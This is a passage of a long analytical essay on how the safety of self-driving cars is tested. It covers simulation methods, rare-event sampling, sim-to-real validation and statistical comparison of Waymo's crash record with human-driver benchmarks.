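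Developers often want to claim that their tests cover the operational design domain. With ten settings for each quantity, the three quantities in the pedestrian scenario give 1,000 combinations, but ten quantities would give 10 billion. Developers therefore have to sample combinations or settle for covering every pair of values, as the SMIRK team did. Even testing every combination covers only the quantities somebody chose to vary. The pedestrian scenario has no second car that could throw the pedestrian into the tested car's path, so running every combination would not have exposed the fault behind the Cruise dragging.

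The 2% figure is also not a crash probability. Fremont and colleagues made every value in each range equally likely, but real pedestrians may rarely hesitate for three seconds in the middle of a road. To estimate a crash rate from scenario results, developers need to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

### Oversampling danger

Importance sampling combines the two kinds of information. Testers make dangerous situations much more common than they are on the road, then give each result a weight that corrects for this. The estimated probability of a crash is

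P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, xᵢ is the situation in test i, and cᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. The situation has probability p(xᵢ) in natural driving and q(xᵢ) in the tests.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously close in one motorway mile out of 10,000. The self-driving system crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so it has one crash per million miles. Simulating natural traffic would take about 100 million miles to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If testers instead put a dangerous cut-in into every second mile, they get about 100 crashes in 20,000 miles. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is

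100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

This is the correct rate, from one five-thousandth of the driving.

The estimate is right on average if q gives some chance to every situation in which the system could crash. But a developer runs only one set of tests. Suppose an unforeseen problem also makes the system crash in one ordinary mile in a million, doubling its true crash rate. The tests include only 10,000 ordinary miles, so there is a 99% chance that this crash never appears. The estimate then stays at about one per million, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 1% of cases, the crash appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to around 100 per million.

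Traffic with many vehicles makes the weights harder to control. Each vehicle makes a choice several times a second, and the weight of a test is the product of p/q over all the choices. If each of 100 choices were 10% more likely in natural traffic than in the test, the weight would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few tests with huge weights could then dominate the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept most of these ratios at 1. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles normally follow a model of recorded human driving. When a crash becomes possible, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The researchers trained this network to make the final estimate as precise as possible, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

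Training it was difficult because dangerous events are rare in simulated driving. The researchers discarded the harmless moments and joined the critical ones together. In a simpler experiment, where a network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned from the remaining steps, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

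| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car running the open-source system Autoware drove among vehicles that existed only in the simulator. The results call for some caution because there were very few tests. The margin of error is calculated from the same 156 or 117 runs as the estimate, so it would not reflect a type of crash that happened not to occur in those runs.

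To validate the method, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural simulated traffic on the two-lane motorway. After weighting, the results from the trained traffic matched those from natural traffic in overall crash rate and in the types and severity of crashes. The natural runs had a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, which implies only about 37 crashes, so the comparison for any one type of crash rests on few events. More importantly, this validation compares one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with those from their model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model's drivers, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be about a third of the true rate, however many tests the developer runs. The tests also varied only in traffic and road layout, leaving out weather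 and other conditions that affect perception.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the underlying difficulty as a "curse of rarity", in which dangerous events are so rare, among so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about them. They show mathematically what this does to training. Suppose dangerous events make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data, and the rest contributes nothing on average to what the network should learn. Under simplifying assumptions, including the rest makes the variance of the training signal at least 10ʳ times as large, or at least a million times as large for events that make up one part in a million. They note that existing methods for unbalanced perception data can handle ratios up to about 1,000, while the ratios that matter for safety often exceed a million.

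The problem grows as systems improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. It also affects the tests. Liu and Feng point out that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complicated scenes, which is why many accelerated methods have covered only short scenarios with a few moving objects.

### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to fix faults can search for crashes without knowing how often the faults occur. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, a program controls part of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in the sensors. Reinforcement learning rewards the program for causing a crash and penalises it for improbable actions, so it tends to find the more likely ways for the system to fail.

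Without a penalty for improbable behaviour, generated tests may be unrealistic. Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest the tested car, rewarding it for every crash with no such penalty. In one of the resulting crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in by cutting in front, changing lanes beside it and accelerating from behind, which human drivers might never do together. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises the same concern about generated tests in general, that the failures they produce may never happen in the real world.

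Searching for perception errors is harder because there are so many possible images. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, and most errors do no harm. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrowed the search for an emergency braking system in several steps:

1. They wrote the safety requirement as a formal rule, in this case that the distance to the vehicle ahead must always stay above zero.
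2. They simulated the car without any images, first as if the image classifier were always right and then as if it were always wrong.
3. They picked out the starting speeds and distances at which the car was safe with the perfect classifier but crashed with the useless one. Only there could the classifier's answer decide the outcome.
4. They searched for pictures from this region that the real classifier got wrong, varying the position of the vehicle ahead and the brightness.
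5. They put each error back into the full simulation to see whether the car broke the rule.

In this system, radar handled obstacles up to 30 metres away, so the classifier mattered only beyond that. At 25 mph, missing a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead led to a crash, but the same kind of error at 45 metres did not. Another classifier failed on a vehicle about five metres ahead, which made no difference because the radar covered that distance. The method therefore separates dangerous errors from harmless ones, which a test score cannot do. In a second experiment, a cow-recognition network was right on 95% of its validation images, but most of the errors the search found made the car hit the cow.

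This kind of search can show that a system breaks a rule. If it finds nothing, the system may still have failures, and Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove such systems correct. They tested simple braking systems with one camera and acknowledge that testing a full self-driving system with several sensors would need far more computing power.

### Simulating the sensors

To test perception as part of the whole system, a simulator has to generate the images and lidar returns that the car would record. In older simulators such as CARLA, artists and engineers build the scenery by hand, which limits how realistic and varied it can be. Newer simulators learn to generate sensor data from recordings of real roads.

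One method reconstructs a scene from a recorded drive, so that a program can render it from a slightly different position or with a vehicle moved. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) used this method in *NeuroNCAP* to turn ordinary drives into near-crashes. They took 14 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, and moved another vehicle so that it would hit the car in about four seconds unless the car reacted. At each step, the simulator rendered new camera images, the system under test planned a path, and a simple model of the vehicle moved the car along it.

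They tested two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD, with and without an extra step that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that brakes for anything UniAD detects close ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
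| UniAD with extra step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with extra step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule could not avoid an oncoming vehicle, since that required steering. But with the same perception output as UniAD, it stopped for most stationary vehicles, so perception was not the main reason UniAD hit them. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the planners could not handle situations unlike their training data. Every run began with a collision about to happen, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

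Poor images could also have caused the collisions, so the researchers compared the systems' performance on real and rendered versions of the original drives. UniAD's detection score barely changed, from 0.490 to 0.489, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Both also usually detected the threatening vehicle in the edited scenes. But the simulator could not render pedestrians or rain, very close objects had visual flaws, and the vehicle model ignored friction. The simulator could not have reproduced the Cruise dragging, which depended on how a person against the bumper appeared to the lidar.

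Rendering new images at every step takes a lot of computation, so *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) prepares the images in advance. A planner first chooses a four-second path from a real recorded scene. It then plans again from synthetic views of several places the car might have ended up, such as half a metre to the left of the recorded route. The views nearest the end of its first path count most towards its score. This tests whether the planner can recover from its own small errors, which open-loop evaluation does not. Across 83 planners, the score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. It needed a sixth as many runs of the planner as closed-loop simulation. The closed-loop results came from the nuPlan simulator, so the study does not compare either score with driving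 on the road.

Reconstructions become unreliable when the car moves far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured what is there. Generative world models avoid this limit. These large networks learn from many hours of video to generate the next camera frames from the current scene and the car's actions. In February 2026, Waymo announced one built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, partly through written instructions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a lorry facing the wrong way. The announcement contains no measurements of how closely the generated data match real recordings.

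In 2026 NVIDIA released OmniDreams, a world model trained on 21,000 hours of driving. To test it, NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes, first with images from a reconstruction and then with images from OmniDreams. The models ranked in the same order both times, but a random order would match one time in 24. The test was also fairly easy, since three of the four were the same driving model with four cameras, two cameras and one. The best performer was a model that NVIDIA had derived from OmniDreams. This might have given it an unfair advantage in images from OmniDreams, but it also came first in the reconstructions.

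NVIDIA judges a simulator by whether it ranks driving models in the same order as real-world driving would. Its experiment compares two simulators, so the results support a claim to meet that standard only to the extent that the reconstructions match real roads.

### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) point out that a simulated failure may be caused by the synthetic sensor data. They propose searching a collection of real recordings for scenes that match the simulated scenario, then checking whether the system fails on those too. This works for common scenes, but the collection may not include the rare ones for which developers most need simulation.

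Fremont and colleagues compared simulation with physical tests. They had built their pedestrian scenario in a detailed virtual copy of a California test track, so they could stage it on the track itself with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. They chose two combinations that were unsafe in simulation and five that were safe, and ran each several times.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
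|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

One of the unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous tests, but 23 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if the runs were independent, 5 out of 8 would be consistent with a true share from about 24% to 91%.

Individual runs differed much more. In one combination that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator but 1.94 metres in the first track run. When Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

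The researchers also examined why the car behaved unsafely on the track. In the collision, perception failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another unsafe run, prediction wrongly forecast that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four, the planner switched between yielding and going first. A simulator that reproduced only the planning fault would have correctly reported some unsafe runs but missed the cause of the collision.

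Matching the crash rate is even harder. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with the real figure of 1.21. The researchers had adjusted the simulator to fit the real crash statistics, so the match is less impressive than it looks. They had to do this because a model that learns from ordinary driving can be accurate nearly all the time and still crash far too often. If each trip through the roundabout covers about 100 metres, the real rate is one crash in roughly 83,000 trips. A model that drives realistically on 9,999 trips out of 10,000 and crashes on the other one has about eight times the real crash rate.

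The simulator also reproduced how close vehicles came to each other in near misses. This is better evidence if the researchers did not tune the model to that measure. They may not have, since the only examples they give of what they fitted are crash rates and crash types. The method still needs a good local crash record, which many places may not have. Yan and colleagues note that human drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car, and the model learned only from traffic among human drivers.

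Nobody can adjust a learned simulator in this way for events missing from its data. A world model trained on general video can combine familiar elements into a scene that no self-driving car has recorded, such as an elephant on a road. But developers cannot check whether the generated lidar returns match those of a real elephant, or whether it moves as a frightened elephant would. The test is useful if the car drives straight at the elephant, because developers can investigate the fault, but if the car stops, they know only that it stops for this version of an elephant. They also cannot use the simulator to estimate how often the event will occur, because they choose when an elephant appears.

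Other events will be missing because nobody thinks to request them. Before December 2023, an engineer at Waymo might have asked for a towed pickup, but probably not for one whose steered rear axle made it travel at an angle to its tow truck. Without that request, a learned simulator would probably have made the pickup follow in line, as nearly all towed vehicles do. If the car's prediction component had learned the same pattern, its wrong prediction would have looked correct in the simulated tests. This risk is greater when the simulator and the driving software share a foundation model, as Waymo's do.

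### Valid for a stated use

Supporters of simulation can reply that no model matches reality in every respect, and a simulator only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose. A simulator with crude graphics may be adequate for testing whether a planner leaves enough room when merging, if the test supplies the positions of other vehicles directly. It would be useless for testing whether a camera can cope with low sun. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a systematic way to assign each test to equipment that will give a sufficiently valid result. UN rules similarly require developers to show that their virtual tests are credible.

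This reply works well for modest purposes, such as choosing which tests to run on a track. For that, developers need a simulator whose unsafe cases are unsafe in reality more often than its safe cases are, and the results from Fremont and colleagues support that use. Their track tests took eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete about 25 runs, so even a rough guide to which runs are worth staging saves a lot of work.

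Comparing two versions of the software is more demanding, but some of the simulator's errors cancel out. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common in the simulator as on the road, crashes from cut-ins double for both versions, and the version that handles cut-ins better still comes out ahead. The errors do not cancel if the new version handles cut-ins better but fog worse, and the simulated fog is too thin, so the developer would choose the wrong version. Running the same comparison in several simulators, as researchers cited in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* recommend, would help to reveal this mistake if the simulators' fog differed.

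A simulator validated for one version of the software may not be valid for the next. In the study by Ljungbergh and colleagues, the same rendered images left UniAD's detection score almost unchanged but lowered VAD's by 8%. A sensor simulator's accuracy therefore depends partly on the network that processes its images. Developers who retrain the perception network need to compare rendered and real images again, even if the simulator has not changed.

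Using a simulator to certify that situations are safe requires much more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the runs the simulator classes as safe would be unsafe on the track, developers need 300 independent track runs of such cases without an unsafe result, by the rule of three. At the pace of the California tests, the eight people would need twelve days to do this for a single scenario. A company could do this for some important scenarios, but not for every kind of situation in a city.

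Estimating the car's crash rate per mile is the most demanding use of simulation, because the simulator must accurately reproduce both how often dangerous situations occur and how the car responds to them. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated miles needed but does not correct errors in either. Yan and colleagues could use five years of police reports to adjust their simulated human traffic at one roundabout. Developers of a new self-driving system have no comparable record until the system has driven enough miles on public roads to produce one.

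## The case for judging the system by its crash record

A new self-driving system has no crash record, but once a fleet has carried passengers for years, supporters of a purely statistical approach would compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same roads. They would not need to know how the software works, just as insurers set premiums for human drivers without studying how they see. The crash record reflects every interaction between components and every unusual situation the cars met, as often as each occurred in real traffic. The comparison therefore does not depend on a model of traffic or an assumption that two sensors fail independently.

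### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for RAND, worked out how many miles such a judgement needs.

"Driving to Safety" uses the rule of three to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

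A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles would pin down its rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet with true rate λ is safer than humans with rate λ₀, the requirement is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

Here 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

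| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes. They thought even these figures were optimistic, because the formulas treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that their report ignores two treatments of the problem in aerospace, by Butler and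 Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, published almost a quarter of a century earlier.

RAND's conclusion covers only test driving before deployment, so a large commercial fleet may still provide useful evidence afterwards. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times as many as RAND's hypothetical fleet. The number of miles needed also falls quickly as the difference between the cars' crash rate and that of human drivers grows.

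### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with a human benchmark. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows the counts implied by the published differences and percentages. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the benchmark.

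| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. For the serious crashes, the upper limit is the average μ at which a count of three or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

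e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

This gives an upper limit of μ = 8.8. The lower limit, at which three or more would be equally unlikely, is 0.62. Dividing both limits by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate.

Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, but an error in the benchmark or the count might. The benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high for the interval to include the human rate. A missing case would matter more, because the count is only three. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication. Recent crashes are presumably the most likely to be missing. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026) and a 94% reduction over 220 million miles in June (Waymo, 2026). Those percentages are consistent with a count that stayed at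 three while the expected number rose from about 38 to 58. If three more cases were found, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

The other two outcomes have enough events to show which types of crash were reduced most. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over collisions caused by the driver behind it.

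### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, which covers even minor contacts. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, so the comparison doesn't cover the freeway driving in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May 2026.

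The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo records only its own miles, so it has to use the rate per vehicle. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's per-vehicle rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

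NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If police records miss some of those crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

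Waymo also adjusts for place, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's own miles driven there. This also accounts for some other differences in driving conditions, but not for time of day, because Waymo lacks data on human mileage by time of day.

Waymo's researchers developed this method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (2024), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.14 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and broke it down into eleven crash types. The estimates have been stable. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than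 human drivers* gives an 83% reduction in airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, close to the latest figure for all five areas.

### Checks from outside the company

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), Zipper quoted the researcher Henry Liu, who said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of robotaxis' safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download Waymo's data, and that journalists who check its crash reports have occasionally found errors. The article also conceded that an outside analysis would be more credible.

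The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a study in July that handled the reporting problem differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

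The study's human injury rates also allow a check on Waymo's benchmark. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo's benchmark | Without the reporting correction | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two sources agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure after removing the correction. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Weighting by place is sound in principle, since a taxi downtown faces more hazards than a commuter in a quiet suburb. Waymo's San Francisco rate, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles,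 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure. The rate is lower than both figures, but the size of the advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on an adjustment that Waymo's own researchers designed.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. In 3.8 million miles of driving, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a follow-up study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86%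 and 90%. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they come closer to measuring the crashes that Waymo's cars caused. However, they also depend on who decides to claim, and these studies were not independent of Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can therefore include every operator. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, self-driving cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one.

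Jang also found a weakness in relying on the operators' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given the accounts produced the same result in only seven of these, although it was instructed to use only the contact points. The operators' wording seems to have affected its results. Human readers may be less influenced by such wording, but the IIHS study relied on the same accounts.

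### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million rider-only miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and then a different car hit and killed the motorcyclist. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so its count of three serious crashes presumably includes both.

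In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.8 fatal crashes in Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo had two. The Poisson interval for that count is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 91% below the human rate to more than two and a half times as high.

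Even with the later miles, Waymo's record through June 2026 cannot show that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same 271.3 million miles. Waymo's confidence interval would lie below that number only if its cars had been in zero or one, and they had already been in two. Waymo accepts that it lacks the miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, it has also withdrawn a claim that it is already reducing fatalities.

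Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told The New Republic that Waymo would need about a billion miles before anyone knew how fatalities would turn out. The Poisson calculation supports an estimate of that size. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes in a billion miles. If Waymo had half as many, about 11, the interval would run from 5.5 to 19.7 and exclude the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach a billion miles about three and a half years after June 2026. Koopman had estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was much smaller, that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver.

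The result also depends on how deaths are counted. The Argument criticised Zipper for comparing human miles per death with Waymo's miles per fatal crash, which makes Waymo look worse because most fatal crashes involve several vehicles. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles in the crash. By that method, Waymo's share of the two deaths was a third of one and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 in total, compared with about 1.6 for human drivers over 127 million miles. The Argument agrees that these numbers prove nothing by themselves and bases its case on airbag deployments and serious injuries. A fleet with far fewer serious crashes will probably also have fewer fatal ones, unless the software has some rare way of causing unusually severe crashes, which a low rate of ordinary crashes would not reveal.

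### Empty cars and average drivers

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that empty cars explain little of either reduction.

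Jang's data show a larger effect. Among 167 driverless crashes from all operators, someone was hurt in 44% of those with passengers in the self-driving car and 14% of those without. If crashes of empty cars had injured someone as often as crashes of occupied ones, there would have been 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Applying that factor to Waymo's latest figures lowers its reduction from 82% to about 72%. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may take place on different roads and at different hours. An empty car that injures nobody still benefits the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel that benefit.

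Critics also object to using the average human crash rate for comparison because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than this average does not make a fleet "safe", though they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation but says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The gap in serious crashes is large enough to allow for a stricter standard. If careful drivers had half the average rate, they would have had 29 serious crashes to Waymo's 3, which is still a 90% reduction.

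Human ride-hailing drivers would be another natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) collected estimates of their crash rate in San Francisco, which ranged from 15.5 to 50.5 crashes per million miles depending on the source. Waymo's early driverless rate of 14.1 was slightly below the lowest estimate and far below the highest.

Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions. Neither Waymo's data nor its benchmark includes much snow. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio in 2026 after an incident on a flooded road. The Argument answers that a city has to decide about a particular company on its own streets, not about robotaxis everywhere. This answer works for a city where the fleet already has a record.

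### Companies without a published mileage

The same San Francisco study shows that crash rates can distinguish a better system from a worse one. Cruise's driverless cars had about 60 crashes per million miles, roughly four times Waymo's rate, though over less than a million miles. The comparison was possible because California's regulator collected mileage from both companies.

No federal rule requires operators to report their miles, and Teoh and colleagues restricted their comparison to Waymo because other companies release little or no mileage data. They identified 53 crashes involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. Tesla's statistics for supervised driving measure the software and an attentive human together, so they cannot replace the missing data on its robotaxis.

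The crash reports have faults too. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Jang also found that towing is a poor sign of severity, because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, however slight the damage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

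### Evidence that arrives after the risk

Even with perfect reporting, a crash record can reveal a dangerous system only after it has injured people. Suppose a new system has serious crashes at twice the human rate. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have six serious crashes in 28 million miles, and the new system would have twelve. The lower limit of the system's Poisson interval, 6.2, would not exceed the human figure until it had driven that far. Counting injury crashes of any kind would reveal the problem after about 1.6 million miles, so regulators should look at common outcomes first.

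RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* counters that delay also harms people, because human drivers keep crashing while developers gather proof. In a RAND model cited by Waymo, deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it still requires some prior evidence that the cars are at least slightly safer, and a system that has never operated without a driver has no driverless record to provide it.

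A crash rate also does little to help engineers find a fault. The excess of front-to-rear collisions among Waymo's injury crashes might be due to careless drivers behind, false detections that make the car brake, or a planner that stops the car where people do not expect it. Engineers have to examine individual crashes to distinguish these causes. Dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone may not appear in the rate. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars moved off too early near stopped school buses, and a regulator looking only at injury rates could have missed the problem.

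The record also covers Waymo's whole service as it operated, including the remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations. It averages over many past software releases, so it does not test the next one. Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case, not these statistics, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check whether that decision was right.

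## The case for training the whole system end to end

A crash record can show how safe a car is even if nobody understands how its software makes decisions. Developers of end-to-end systems will probably rely on such records more than other developers, because their software has few separate parts to test. These developers include Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

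### One network instead of many stages

Supporters object first to the interfaces between stages. For the pedestrian behind the van, the object list gives her class, position and speed. The camera image may also show that she is looking at her phone, but the planner cannot use this if engineers left no place for it in the list. An end-to-end network can learn to pass on any useful information. Uber's software in Tempe shows how much harm a badly designed interface can do, since it discarded the woman's tracking history whenever it changed her label.

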